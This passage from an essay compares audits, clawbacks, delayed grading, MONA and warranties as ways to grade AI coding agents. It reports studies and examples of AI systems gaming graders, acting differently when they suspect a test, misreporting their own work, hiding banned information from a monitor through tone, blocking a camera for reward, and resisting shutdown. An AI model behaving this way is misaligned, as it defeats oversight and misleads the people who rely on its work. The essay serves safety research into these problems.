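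Training makes this worse, because it favours whatever the grader misses. Suppose, using those two figures, that 90 per cent of cosmetic attempts are of a kind that passes the grader 0.2 per cent of the time, and the other 10 per cent are of a kind that passes 23 per cent of the time. The grader misses 2.5 per cent overall, which looks excellent. If one round of training makes each kind more common in proportion to how often it passes, the second kind grows from 10 to 93 per cent of cosmetic attempts, and the same grader now misses 21 per cent overall.

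Even then, if honest work passes more than 23 per cent of the time, it will spread faster than cosmetic work. So a fallible grader does the most harm on tasks the agent can rarely do honestly. A miss rate measured before training also soon goes out of date, so someone has to keep measuring it.

The repeat visits in Gujarat suggest a way to check an AI grader. People would regrade a random sample of the work it has graded, without seeing its verdicts, and the developer would use the results to correct or replace the grader. The sample has to include work that passed, because rechecking only flagged work would reveal the grader's false alarms but not its misses. If 3 per cent of passes are wrong, checking 100 of them at random gives a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one error.

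Another method is to plant work with known faults and see whether the grader finds them. Duflo and colleagues mention a similar idea from economic theory, in which an employer secretly changes something and checks whether the monitor reports it. Planting faults takes little effort and directly measures how often the grader misses them. Its weakness, which AISI found, is that planted faults may be much easier to detect than the ones a trained agent produces.

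Human checks also need to be thorough. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the researcher peralice (2026) describes skimming runs that AI graders had marked as cheating by Claude Fable 5.2. The model's own account of its work made it seem that the graders had bugs. A closer look showed that the numbers in that account differed significantly from those in its code. The graders had been right, and anyone who only skimmed the runs would have overruled them.

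### Agents that suspect a test

Recent AI models often suspect they are being tested, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no such awareness to nearly American levels within a few months.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested can affect what it does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that in 43 per cent of its audit transcripts, Claude Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. Anthropic gave little indication of whether this made the choices better or worse.

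Polluters behaved better on monitored days, but Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that six models at OpenAI all behaved worse in tests than in comparable real use. The tests covered how an agent responds to a warning, a restriction or an obstacle during a long task. Telling the models that they were in a test made no significant difference. Telling them what the test was for made a large difference, positive or negative depending on whether the stated purpose was correct.

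In a small experiment that fits this pattern, peralice added one line to a task saying that it belonged to a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34 per cent of runs without the line and 7 per cent with it, while the older Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. The line revealed the test's purpose as well as its existence. The experiment took a couple of days and used one very obvious trap, so the result may not hold elsewhere. Fable 5.2 also cheated on a more ordinary programming task, where the opportunity to cheat was less obvious.

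An agent may recognise some audits in advance and do honest work only for those. In the earlier example with a fine of 200, auditing 15 per cent of passes was enough. The auditor would need to examine about 27 per cent if the agent could recognise half of the audits, and about 64 per cent if it could recognise nine in ten.

One response is to make tests more realistic. AISI built a simulated workplace for a coding agent, and none of the models it tested reliably distinguished the simulation from real use. But newer models may well learn to recognize it.

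Auditing real work after delivery is a more dependable solution. If the auditor picks the sample after the work is finished, the agent has nothing to recognise while it is working. The repeat visits in Gujarat had this advantage, because the auditors had already taken their readings when the engineers arrived. An agent's suspicion that it is being tested is a serious problem for staged tests, but a much smaller one for random inspection of ordinary jobs. An agent could still behave well throughout training and differently in use, which is a reason to inspect both.

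### What an audit can change

Audits meet some of the four conditions for a remedy better than others. They are good at finding existing defects that a short check would miss, but less good at finding defects that depend on later events. A programmer who closely read the narrow repair to the scheduling program might have noticed that it should have covered the whole file, but automatic tests run at the time would not have shown this.

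Audits are best at tracing a defect to its cause. The auditor examines one job soon after delivery, before other agents and people have edited the same files, and usually knows which agent did the work. A defect reported in a complaint six months later is much harder to trace.

Whether an audit changes the model depends on when it happens. In training, the developer can lower the reward for an episode that fails the audit, if the result arrives before the model's next update. Once the model is in use, a failed audit lets the customer reject the job or refuse to pay, but doesn't by itself change the model. Warning the agent about audits in its instructions might also deter some models, as the added line did with Fable 5.2, but that line seems to have had almost no effect on the previous model.

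The greatest doubt about audits is whether they lead to a worse form of gaming. Audited officials in Java moved from taking money to hiring relatives, which was probably less harmful, since the villages got more road for their money. An audited agent could move to faults that are harder to find, as happened with models that learned to hide their intentions when developers trained on their written reasoning. A developer can watch for this by keeping one kind of audit out of the reward, like the exams in Kenya that didn't count toward the prizes. If auditors find fewer and fewer defects in the rewarded audits but as many as before in the unrewarded one, the agent has probably learned where the auditors look.

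## Clawbacks and delayed grading

Auditors usually examine work soon after delivery, so they can miss defects that only later events expose. To account for these defects and reward lasting value, an employer can make pay depend on what happens after delivery. With a clawback, the employer takes back a bonus already paid. With deferred pay, the employer withholds part of a bonus and can cancel it if the work turns out badly.

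### Recovering bonuses from American executives

The law firm Ballard Spahr (2022) explains that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 allowed clawbacks only when misconduct had forced a company to correct its accounts. The SEC adopted a broader rule, Rule 10D-1, in October 2022. Under the SEC's *Listing Standards for Recovery of Erroneously Awarded Compensation* (2023), stock exchanges must require every listed company to adopt and follow a clawback policy.

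A restatement, which is a correction of accounts the company has already published, triggers the clawback. Even small corrections count, according to JD Supra's *What You Need to Know About the SEC's Final Clawback Rules*, and the company must recover the money whether or not the executive was at fault. The rule covers pay that current and former executive officers received in the three financial years before the company had to restate. Cooley PubCo (2022) quotes the SEC's acknowledgement that some officers will lose money over an error in which they "did not play a direct role". The SEC justifies this by saying that the law aims to recover pay that executives received by mistake, whoever made the mistake.

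The company takes back only the part of the bonus that the executive would not have received under the corrected figures. If a company reports a profit of $20 million and later corrects it to $18 million, a finance chief paid 1 per cent of profit returns $20,000 of a $200,000 bonus. One who got a flat $200,000 for reaching $20 million returns all of it. The SEC allows a few exceptions, for example when recovering the money would cost more than the company would get back.

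Companies have rarely had to use these policies. National Law Review's *SEC Compensation Recovery Rule* (2026) counts 235 companies that flagged corrections to past accounts in 2025 and only eight clawbacks, up from two the year before. Many corrections don't change the figure that determined a bonus, and some companies pay no bonuses of that kind. The low count is therefore weak evidence about whether the rule deters anyone.

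Rule 10D-1 was still in force in November 2026, when the SEC proposed to simplify what companies publish about executive pay. *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026) would change how companies report clawbacks, but Rule 10D-1 isn't on its list of rules to amend.

Taking back only the excess is a weak deterrent. An executive who falsifies a sale to earn $200,000, with a 10 per cent chance of a restatement, keeps $180,000 on average, while an honest report of $18 million would have earned nothing. In the terms of the earlier audit example, the executive can lose the reward but faces no fine. Any further deterrence has to come from dismissal, lawsuits or disgrace.

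### Holding back bankers' pay in Britain

British rules for bankers rely more on deferral, since a loan can look profitable for years before the borrower stops paying. They apply to staff whose decisions can seriously affect a bank's risks. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) relaxed the rules with effect from 16 October 2025, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2025). Another law firm, Reed Smith, reports that the deferral period is now four years for all of these staff, including senior managers. Higher-paid senior managers previously waited up to seven years, then held part of the award for another 6 to 12 months, according to the Bank of England's *PRA and FCA announce changes to banker bonuses for 2025*.

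A bank can also reclaim bonuses it has paid. Rules that the PRA introduced in 2015 and extended in 2016 allowed this for seven years from the award, or ten for senior managers under investigation. The triggers were misbehaviour, serious error or a serious failure of risk management. Fault matters more under these rules than in America, because the bank has to consider how close each person was to the failure and how much responsibility they had.

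Cancelling unpaid money is much easier than recovering money someone has spent. Suppose a banker with a £100,000 bonus receives £40,000 at once and the rest in four yearly instalments of £15,000. If a loan fails after two and a half years, the bank can cancel the remaining £30,000, but it has to pursue the banker for the other £70,000. If the loan fails in year five, the bank has nothing left to cancel. The shorter the deferral period, the more the bank has to rely on clawback.

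The longer a bonus is deferred, the less it is worth to the banker. To a banker who discounts the future at 10 per cent a year, a pound due in four years is worth 68p today and a pound due in seven years is worth 51p. Banks may have to make up the difference with larger bonuses or higher salaries, and salaries are not subject to deferral or clawback.

### Fewer misstatements and less research

Many American companies adopted clawbacks voluntarily before the SEC required them, which let researchers compare their accounts before and after adoption. *The Effects of Firm-Initiated Clawback Provisions on Earnings Quality and Auditor Behavior* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2012) found that restatements became less common after adoption. The accounts may have improved, but because a restatement triggers the clawback, executives also had a new reason to argue that an error was too small to require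 a restatement.

In *Substitution between Real and Accruals-Based Earnings Management after Voluntary Adoption of Compensation Clawback Provisions* (2015), the same researchers found that accrual management (changing profit through accounting choices) fell after firms adopted clawbacks. But real earnings management, such as cutting research, rose, and total earnings management did not fall. Profits improved at first, but the improvement reversed after three years.

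The reversal makes it less likely that these firms were only cutting waste, which should raise profits permanently. However, unusually good years are often followed by ordinary ones even without gaming. The firms had also chosen to adopt clawbacks, so they may have been changing other things at the same time.

The earlier example of the firm $2 million short of its target shows why an executive might switch. Suppose the finance chief gets $200,000 for reaching $20 million and would give up $10,000 to avoid cancelling research. Suppose also that a sale booked before the rules allow has a 10 per cent chance of leading to a restatement.

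| | Executive's gain, no clawback | Executive's gain, with clawback | Loss to the business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report $18 million | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Book a sale too early | $200,000 | $180,000 | 0 |
| Cancel useful research | $190,000 | $190,000 | $1 million |

The clawback leads the executive to cancel the research instead of booking the sale early, so the company loses $1 million to prevent a false entry. The table leaves out the harm to investors who rely on false accounts, which can be large. Better detection of false sales wouldn't help, because even if every false sale led to a restatement, cancelling the research would still earn the executive $190,000 more than an honest report.

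A penalty tied to one kind of detection reduces gaming only if every other way of gaming is already less attractive than honest work. Otherwise people switch to the next best method, which may do more damage. A broader trigger, such as the British "failure of risk management", is harder to avoid by changing methods. But it depends on someone's judgement about what went wrong and who was responsible, so disputes are more likely than with a corrected profit figure.

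AI training can produce the same switch even if the agent calculates nothing. Suppose editing the tests passes 95 per cent of the time, hard-coding the answers 90 per cent and honest work 60 per cent. A developer who withdraws the reward for edited tests will then mostly get hard-coded answers.

### What could anyone take back from an agent?

A clawback works only on someone who still has something to lose when the defect appears. A copy of an AI model has no savings and often keeps no memory after its session ends. If a program fails a year after an agent repaired it, the developer may have replaced the model several times by then.

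*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) illustrates the problem with a story set in 2030. A user lets an AI agent improve a home internet connection, and the agent starts 17 copies of itself and consults agents from other companies. Three months later the FBI arrives, because one of the agents had used a defence contractor's network. By then some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can establish which one approved using the network.

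The law could hold responsible the user or a company that made one of the models. Arbel and colleagues support that where a person could have prevented the harm, but they argue it isn't enough. The person may be bankrupt or abroad, and supervising every decision would defeat the purpose of using an agent. They propose an "A-corp", a company owned by identifiable people and run by AI agents. It would hold money and computing power in its own name, and a digital certificate would link each action to it. A court could take assets from the A-corp long after the AI copies that did the work had ceased to exist.

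For example, an A-corp might charge $10,000 for a repair that later fails, and a court might order it to return the money. It could then afford less computing power, which agents need for almost any goal. Arbel and colleagues expect the agents in charge to take precautions for that reason, and badly run A-corps to go out of business.

This would provide something to claw back, but it might not change the agents' behaviour. An agent whose only goal was to complete the repair would already have achieved it by the time the penalty arrived. The same model could also run thousands of A-corps, and the bankruptcy of one wouldn't change the model. Nor could an A-corp with only $2,000 return $10,000. Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability for the owners, but would let courts pursue owners who had given the A-corp too little money.

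It is also unclear whether an agent would treat a penalty to another copy as its own loss. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research in which some models resisted being shut down. Those models resisted more when the researchers told them that the computer held their only copy. This suggests that some models distinguish between losing one copy and losing all of them, so a penalty aimed at a single copy might have little effect. (It could also be a response to more dramatic wording.)

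### Changing the reward after the episode

During training, a developer can take back the reward itself, which changes the model. The most direct method is to wait before setting the reward. For example, an agent repairs a program and the developer saves the files. Other agents then attempt the next few changes to that program, and the developer bases the reward for the original repair on how those attempts go.

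Delayed grading needn't take months. Developers can draw coding tasks from the history of a real project, as Pan and colleagues did in their maintenance experiment. That history already includes the changes that came next, and agents could attempt them within hours. But scoring one repair with two follow-up tasks takes roughly three times as much computing as scoring the repair alone.

Later results are also noisy. If the next task succeeds 43 per cent of the time after a sound repair and 35 per cent after a hollow one, a developer would need nearly 600 follow-up attempts after each kind of repair to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Training averages over many episodes, so an agent can still learn from such a weak signal, but slowly.

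A developer can also keep a record of each episode, lower its reward if a customer later reports a defect, and train the model on the updated record. But the current model may no longer behave like the one in the record. A standard correction weights each old action by how likely the new model is to take it, compared with the old model, and multiplies these weights across the episode. If the new model is 0.9 times as likely to take each of 50 actions, the weight for the whole episode is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. The developer can skip this correction, but then the model learns mainly from mistakes it might no longer make.

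A simpler approach is often to turn the defect into a new test and give the current model the old task again. This avoids the problem of outdated behaviour and trains the current model to avoid the defect, even if the model that produced the defect is no longer in use. It works only for defects that the developer has found and a test can reproduce.

Training also has to link a late verdict to the right action. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions and one of them causes a failure weeks later. Simple training methods make all 200 less likely. The 199 harmless actions also appear in successful episodes, so most of this error cancels out over many attempts, but a rare defect may not occur often enough for that. Some methods also shrink rewards for each step of delay. At 1 per cent a step, a penalty that comes 500 steps after the mistake has less than 1 per cent of its original size.

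When other agents have worked on the program in the meantime, the developer first has to find out whose change caused the failure. They can undo the changes one at a time and rerun the test, much as Ma and colleagues disabled parts of the library. This takes many more test runs when the failure depends on several changes together.

### Advice judged after the purchase

A developer can avoid most of the delay by simulating what happens next. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried this in *RLHS* with chatbots that advise shoppers. Companies often train such chatbots on ratings that customers give at the end of a conversation, before the customers know whether the advice was good. The rating is a deadline score, and the lasting value is whether the customer gets a suitable product at a good price.

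In each simulated conversation, a customer chose between three products or bought nothing. The chatbot could see each product's price and eight features, while the customer had to ask about them. A larger AI model played the customer and also judged which of two conversations was better. In ordinary training, it judged them as soon as the customer had decided. In the new version, it judged them after learning how the purchase had turned out, such as whether the television had the resolution the customer needed.

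Liang and colleagues scored the true result separately. Buying nothing scored 0 and buying an unsuitable product scored −1. A suitable purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so a customer who paid $500 when the cheapest was $400 scored 0.8. As ordinary training went on, satisfaction rose while the true score fell below zero. In one case the chatbot told a customer that two of three televisions had 8K resolution when none did. The chatbot trained with hindsight correctly replied that none of them had it.

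Liang and colleagues then tested the chatbots on 200 people in ten shopping scenarios, with half using each version.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People could hardly tell the two apart at the end of the conversation, when most companies ask for a rating, but the difference was large once they knew the outcome. The training also made the chatbot more truthful on general tests unrelated to shopping.

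The simulation can work even if its predictions are imperfect. A person rating a chatbot has to guess how the purchase will turn out, and the chatbot can influence that guess by exaggerating. The simulated outcome comes from a model that doesn't rely on the chatbot's claims, so exaggerating can't improve that outcome.

Shopping is an unusually easy case, however, because a table already contains the answer. Predicting whether a repair will survive six months of changes is much harder, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that long, complex processes will need more elaborate simulations. Hindsight can also miss lost opportunities. In the test with people, those who didn't buy anything received no further information, so a chatbot that talked someone out of a good purchase would not have been blamed.

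Some consequences of a coding agent's work would be fairly easy to simulate. For example, a developer could judge a library the agent wrote by having another model try to build a small application with it, as an auditor might.

### What a later reward encourages

The main objection to all of these methods is that they remove the protection a deadline gives. An agent whose reward is final at hand-off gains nothing from influencing the world afterwards, and Cohen and colleagues built their sealed-room design on that principle. If the reward depends on the following six months, the agent has an incentive to do anything that raises the later score, whether or not it improves the work.

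Suppose a program has ten faults and customers would normally report eight of them. An honest agent that fixes half the faults might bring the reports down to four. An agent that turns off the program's error messages might bring them down to two, with all ten faults still there. Grading on complaints would favour the second agent. An agent could also reduce complaints by making faults hard to trace or by discouraging customers from complaining.

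Delaying the reward also makes continued access more valuable to an agent. An agent graded at hand-off has no use for a password that works the next day, but one graded on the next six months could use it to repair faults before anyone noticed them, or to delete the records of those faults. The agent might also try to stop people from lowering its past rewards, a danger that *Scheming AIs* warned about.

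Even carefully designed delayed grading can reward manipulation. Grading later improves work because it rewards actions for their effect on later events, but an agent can produce a good later result through manipulation as well as through sound work. A developer who rewards all influence on the future therefore can't expect to get only the honest kind.

The size of the risk depends on what the agent can affect. If the later tests run on an isolated computer a few hours after the episode, the agent can influence them only through the files it leaves behind. It has far more opportunities when real customers are involved or when it keeps working on the same system for a long time. A simulation offers fewer, but an agent could still learn to exploit its flaws.

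### Rewarding foresight instead of results

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes a training method from Google DeepMind that keeps the short deadline and still encourages work with future benefits. An overseer judges each step by how useful it is likely to be later, and the agent gets the reward immediately. What actually happens later doesn't change the reward.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the value of a step includes the rewards that follow it:

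r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward for the current step, r₂ and r₃ are the rewards for the next two, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces later rewards. MONA replaces everything after r₁ with the overseer's approval, A, so the agent maximises

r₁ + A.

The agent therefore has no reason to prepare a trick that would benefit it at a later step. It can still make long plans, but only when the overseer can see why each step is useful.

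In one experiment, a model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, not on how much of the task they covered. Suppose thorough tests and easy tests both earn 1, and the code then earns 0.5 against thorough tests and 1 against easy ones. Ordinary training adds the two rewards, so it favours easy tests by 2 to 1.5. MONA trains the model to write tests using only the reward for the tests, which is 1 in both cases, so easy tests have no advantage.

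The results followed this pattern. The ordinarily trained model learned to write correct but trivial tests, and its code scored well on them but badly on better tests the researchers held back. The MONA model had a lower measured reward but wrote better code. Both models had the same supervision, and the overseer never had to notice that the tests were trivial.

In another experiment, a model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then used the rewritten text to decide on each loan. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the "correct" decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70 per cent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinarily trained model learned to convey it through the tone of the rewritten text, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one.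 The MONA model did about as well as possible without using nationality.

This looks like the executives' switch from a method someone was checking to one nobody was, though the monitor may not have caused it. The researchers once accidentally reversed the penalty, rewarding the model for mentioning nationality, and it still hid the information. They think it tended to avoid the subject before this training began.

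In the third experiment, an agent on a simple grid had to push one block into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a block going in. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera's view with one block and then push both blocks in for double the reward. The MONA agent pushed in one block, as intended.

Farquhar and colleagues also tested making the overseer's approval depend on results. In the loan task, they based the approval for each summary on the decision that a fixed copy of the model made from it. The model again learned to write summaries whose tone pushed the fixed copy towards the decision that scored best. This is direct evidence for the objection, because a developer holding back a reward would also let other agents finish the job and then score the outcome.

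The loan experiment is consistent with the results from the shopping chatbots. In the chatbot experiment, the later outcome accurately measured what the customer wanted, while the immediate rating was easy to influence. In the loan experiment, the later outcome rewarded something the designers had forbidden. The choice between hindsight and foresight therefore depends on whether the later measurement or the overseer's judgement is easier to game in a given task. Farquhar and colleagues expect hindsight to become more dangerous as agents become more capable. They would use foresight and deal with flattery and other one-step tricks separately.

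### The price of foresight

An agent trained with MONA can't learn a good strategy that its overseer fails to appreciate. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players thought the move was a blunder until later in the match, so an overseer would probably have marked it down. They advised against using MONA on the systems of January 2025, because those systems could do too little harm to justify the loss in performance. Agents have since become much more capable, which increases both the danger of hidden tricks and the value of ideas no overseer would have had.

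MONA also does not prevent tricks that fit inside a single step. In the programming experiment, the model could still write code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. Much of the cosmetic work that coding agents do is similar. Shorter steps make tricks easier to see, but an overseer who took one minute to review each of 200 steps would need more than three hours per episode. In practice, an AI model would have to do most of the judging, and it would have the same weaknesses as any other AI grader.

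A compromise is to let the agent plan a few steps ahead and have the overseer judge the rest. In the grid experiment, this helped when the overseer's judgements were unreliable. With a somewhat longer horizon, the agent completed the task without blocking the camera, but with an even longer one, it learned to block it. The researchers could find the safe range of horizons because they already knew about this trick.

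Developers could also use later results to check the overseer but not to reward the agent. If repairs that the overseer approved keep failing three months later, the overseer needs better instructions or a replacement. However, an overseer trained only to predict results would learn to approve tricks that work. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this danger with a prediction market on the loan task, where traders could spot the hidden nationality and correctly bet on a high score. An overseer that learned from complaints could likewise learn to approve switching off error messages, so people would still have to examine why successful repairs had worked.

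## Warranties on finished work

A warranty is a supplier's promise to repair or pay for defects that appear within a set time after delivery. A clawback is hard to apply to an AI agent, which has no savings and may no longer exist when a defect appears. A warranty avoids this problem because it binds the company that develops or sells the agent, and that company has money and a reputation to lose.

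A warranty has two functions. It tells buyers something about work they can't inspect, and it makes the seller pay for defects.

### What a missing warranty reveals

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) considers a seller that has no competitors and deals with each buyer only once. Such a seller has the strongest reason to mislead. Buyers can't judge the product's quality in advance, but anyone can see later whether it has broken down.

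Suppose a machine is worth $1,000 to a buyer if it works and $400 if it breaks down. A full warranty pays the $600 difference. The buyer then gets $1,000 of value either way, so will pay up to $1,000 without knowing the machine's quality. At that price, a seller whose machines break down 10 per cent of the time pays out $60 per machine on average and keeps $940, while one whose machines break down 40 per cent of the time keeps $760.

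Suppose a seller asks $850 for the machine with no warranty. That would be a fair price if half of all sellers were good and half were bad. But a careful buyer will ask which sellers would make this offer. A good seller would earn $90 less from it than from a sale with a full warranty. Only a seller whose machines break down more than 25 per cent of the time would earn more from it, and a machine that unreliable is worth less than $850 on average. The buyer should therefore refuse, and every seller ends up giving a full warranty.

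In this model, every seller gives a full warranty, so the warranty doesn't show which seller is better. It protects buyers well enough that they don't need to know. Anything less than a full warranty is a sign of poor quality. In Michael Spence's 1977 model, better firms give larger warranties, but this result requires buyers to know how warranties and quality are usually related.

Buyers also need a realistic idea of how often products fail. In *Warranties*, a survey of the theory, Wehrt (1998) describes a case in which buyers think products fail only a third as often as they do. The buyers see little point in paying for a warranty, so they choose the less reliable firm, whose product is cheaper without one. Customers who have seen an AI agent only in a good demonstration could make the same mistake.

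### What sound work is worth to the seller

To illustrate the second function, suppose a company sells repairs done by an AI agent, and fixing a defective job costs $200. Defects appear in 30 per cent of cosmetic jobs and 10 per cent of sound ones. Without a warranty, the seller pays nothing in either case.

| Average cost to the seller per job | Cosmetic | Sound | Advantage of sound work |
|---|---|---|---|
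| Full warranty | $60 | $20 | $40 |
| Only 60% of defects can be traced to the seller | $36 | $12 | $24 |
| 60% can be traced, and customers claim for half of those | $18 | $6 | $12 |

A full warranty makes it worthwhile for the seller to spend up to $40 more per job on sound work. If sound work costs an extra $30, a full warranty is enough of an incentive, but a warranty under which only 60 per cent of defects can be traced is not. Customers who never claim weaken the incentive further, a problem Golding (1982) examined for the American consumer regulator in *Warranties as Signals of Product Quality*.

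The seller could restore the $40 advantage by paying $333 for each traced defect. But a customer would then receive $133 more than the repair costs, and so might welcome defects or even cause them.

A warranty that covers only the repair can also be too small. If each defect costs the customer another $800 in lost business, cosmetic work does $200 more harm per job than sound work, but the seller has no reason to spend more than $40 to prevent that harm.

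The incentive affects the seller's decisions and doesn't directly change the model. A seller with 10,000 jobs a year would save $400,000 by switching from cosmetic to sound work, before subtracting the cost of the switch. It could spend some of that on closer checks or a better model. A seller that develops its own model could also use the defects in training, though this carries the risks of delayed grading.

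Warranties on an AI agent's work carry an unusual financial risk. Wehrt distinguishes manufacturing flaws, which affect some of the items sold, from design flaws, which affect all of them. A bad habit in an AI model is more like a design flaw. If the same model does 10,000 repairs, one bad habit could cause thousands of claims at once, and the seller might go bankrupt before paying them.

### A covered buyer may take less care

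Grossman's main argument assumes that buyers can't affect whether the product fails. *Product Warranties and Double Moral Hazard* (Cooper and Ross, 1985) studies products whose performance depends on both the maker and the buyer. A car engine, for example, needs a careful manufacturer and a careful driver, and neither can easily watch the other.

Suppose a customer of the repair company could prevent defects in another 10 per cent of jobs by testing every later change to the program, at a cost of $12 a job. Without a warranty, testing is worth doing because it saves the customer an average of $20 a job in repairs, but a full warranty removes that saving. The customer will keep testing only if the warranty pays no more than $80 of each $200 repair, but an $80 warranty makes sound work worth only $16 more per job to the seller.

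If sound work costs the seller an extra $30, the warranty must pay at least $150 per defect to make sound work worthwhile. No single payment then gives both sides enough reason to take care. In theory, each side should bear the whole loss, but a payment from one to the other can only divide it. When both can adjust their effort gradually, the best warranty is usually partial, and both take somewhat less care than is ideal.

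Sellers often respond with exclusions. Wehrt notes that cover commonly lapses if the buyer tries to open the product, but often lasts longer for parts deep inside that the buyer can't reach. Warranties also tend to be much shorter than the product's life. Cooper and Ross (1988), in *An Intertemporal Model of Warranties*, explain this as a balance between giving the seller a reason to build well and giving the buyer a reason to be careful.

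### Buildings and roads

Defects in a building can take years to appear. British building contracts have traditionally let the customer hold back a few per cent of the price. The customer pays half of this on completion and the rest after a defects period, often a year. On a £1 million job with 5 per cent held back, the builder waits a year after completion for the last £25,000. Customers don't have to sue for money they already hold, just as a bank can cancel an unpaid bonus more easily than it can recover a paid one. But builders have to trust their customers to pay. When the construction company Carillion collapsed in 2018, subcontractors lost money it had held back from them.

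French law makes builders liable for ten years for defects that threaten a building's structure or make it unfit for use, even if the owner can't prove fault. Since 1978 builders have had to insure against this liability. The law also generally requires the owner to buy a policy that pays for repairs before the insurers settle who was responsible. An owner can therefore get a defect repaired even if the builder has gone bankrupt. However, insurance weakens the builder's incentive to do sound work unless insurers charge careless builders more. The law's effect on quality is hard to measure because no comparable group of French builders is exempt from it.

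Some American states have used road warranties, which require the contractor to repair ruts and cracks beyond agreed limits, often for about five years. Wisconsin's transport department reported in 2001 that its warranted asphalt roads were smoother and less damaged than its ordinary ones. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the department had not chosen the warranted roads at random. The oldest warranties were also only just expiring, so it was too early to tell whether those roads would last longer than others.

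### The end of a warranty is another deadline

Suppose a customer reports a fault in month 11 of a one-year warranty. A proper repair costs the seller $200, while a patch that hides the fault for two months costs $50. The seller saves $150 by patching it, and the customer pays for the proper repair in month 13. A longer warranty would give the seller less reason to patch this fault, but the same incentive would return as that warranty neared its end.

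A similar problem arose at Newark Beth Israel Medical Center in New Jersey, where the measure of success was how many transplant patients were alive a year after surgery. Darryl Young, a 61-year-old Navy veteran, received a new heart there in September 2018 and never woke up. In October 2019, the non-profit news organisation ProPublica reported that the transplant programme's director, Mark Zucker, had told staff to keep Young on life support for a full year after the operation and not to raise hospice care or similar choices with the family before then.

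Six of the 38 patients who received hearts there in 2018 died within a year, so the survival rate was 84.2 per cent, compared with 91.5 per cent nationally. One more death in that first year would have lowered it to 81.6 per cent. ProPublica found that the team feared action by federal regulators. Concern about the figures appeared to influence decisions about at least four patients.

There was also an earlier deadline of June 30, when a federally funded report on transplant survival was due out. Becker's Hospital Review, a trade publication, quotes a recording in which Zucker said the team needed to keep Young alive "till June 30 at a minimum".

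One-year survival is usually a good measure of a heart transplant's success, and a far better one than one-week survival. But it counts a patient in a vegetative state the same as one who has gone back to work. In a small programme, the survival rate also depends heavily on luck. A hospital whose expected survival rate matched the national rate would still lose six or more of 38 patients about one time in ten. Luck probably doesn't fully account for Newark's low survival rate, since ProPublica later reported that federal regulators' findings might help to explain it.

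American mortgage guarantees have a similar cut-off. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-backed companies that buy many of the country's home loans, require lenders to promise that each loan met their standards. If a loan didn't, they can make the lender buy it back. For loans bought since 2013, the companies generally give up this right once the borrower has paid on time for 36 months. They relaxed the rule in 2014 to allow up to two late payments. Some promises, such as those about fraud, don't lapse.

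Three years of payments is reasonable evidence that the lender checked the borrower properly, and a default after that is more likely to come from something like a lost job. But suppose buying back a badly checked loan would cost the lender $60,000. The lender can lose that money if the borrower stops paying in month 35, but usually loses nothing if the borrower lasts until month 37. It therefore has a strong reason to help a struggling borrower through the last few payments before the three-year mark. This example shows only that the incentive exists, whereas the Newark recordings show people acting on one.

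Reducing cover gradually makes the final date less important. If the $200 warranty fell evenly to zero over 12 months, postponing a fault by two months would save the seller about $33 at any point in the year, so a $50 patch would never pay. But the customer would have much less protection against defects that appear late.

### Payment per result

A company can also build a kind of warranty into its price. Grossman gives the example of a lawyer who charges $10,000 for winning a case and $1,000 for losing it. The client doesn't need to understand the lawyer's record, because a lawyer who expected to lose would not offer those terms.

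Some software companies already charge per result for AI agents in customer service. Intercom began charging 99 cents for each conversation its agent Fin resolved. A conversation could count as resolved if the customer confirmed that the answer had helped, or left without asking for more help. Its competitor Zendesk introduced a similar charge in 2024, and a case could count as resolved only after 72 hours without further messages.

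The length of that silence matters because it is the deadline. Suppose an agent handles 100 cases and solves 60. Of the 40 customers it fails, 20 come back within a day, 10 more within three days and 5 more within a week, while the last 5 give up.

| Silence required | Cases billed | Unsolved cases billed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 80 | 20 |
| 3 days | 70 | 10 |
| 7 days | 65 | 5 |

A longer wait makes the bill more accurate, but the five who gave up would count as successes even after a year. The seller also earns more if complaining is difficult. An agent that hides the option of speaking to a person, or gives a wrong answer that takes a week to fail, could raise its resolution rate without helping anyone. The buyer can check for this by contacting a random sample of silent customers.

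For a coding agent, a lack of complaints is even weaker evidence of good work. Customers usually notice a broken login at once, but a fragile repair may cause no trouble until someone changes the program months later.

### Escrow and collateral

Hua, Peng and colleagues (2026) write in *Quantifying Trust* that most customers still pay for an agent's work in advance and bear the risk themselves. In April 2026 they proposed a payment standard based on escrow, in which a third party holds the fee until someone has evaluated the work and refunds the customer if it fails. The proposal has an open-source specification and a simulation, but no results from real customers.

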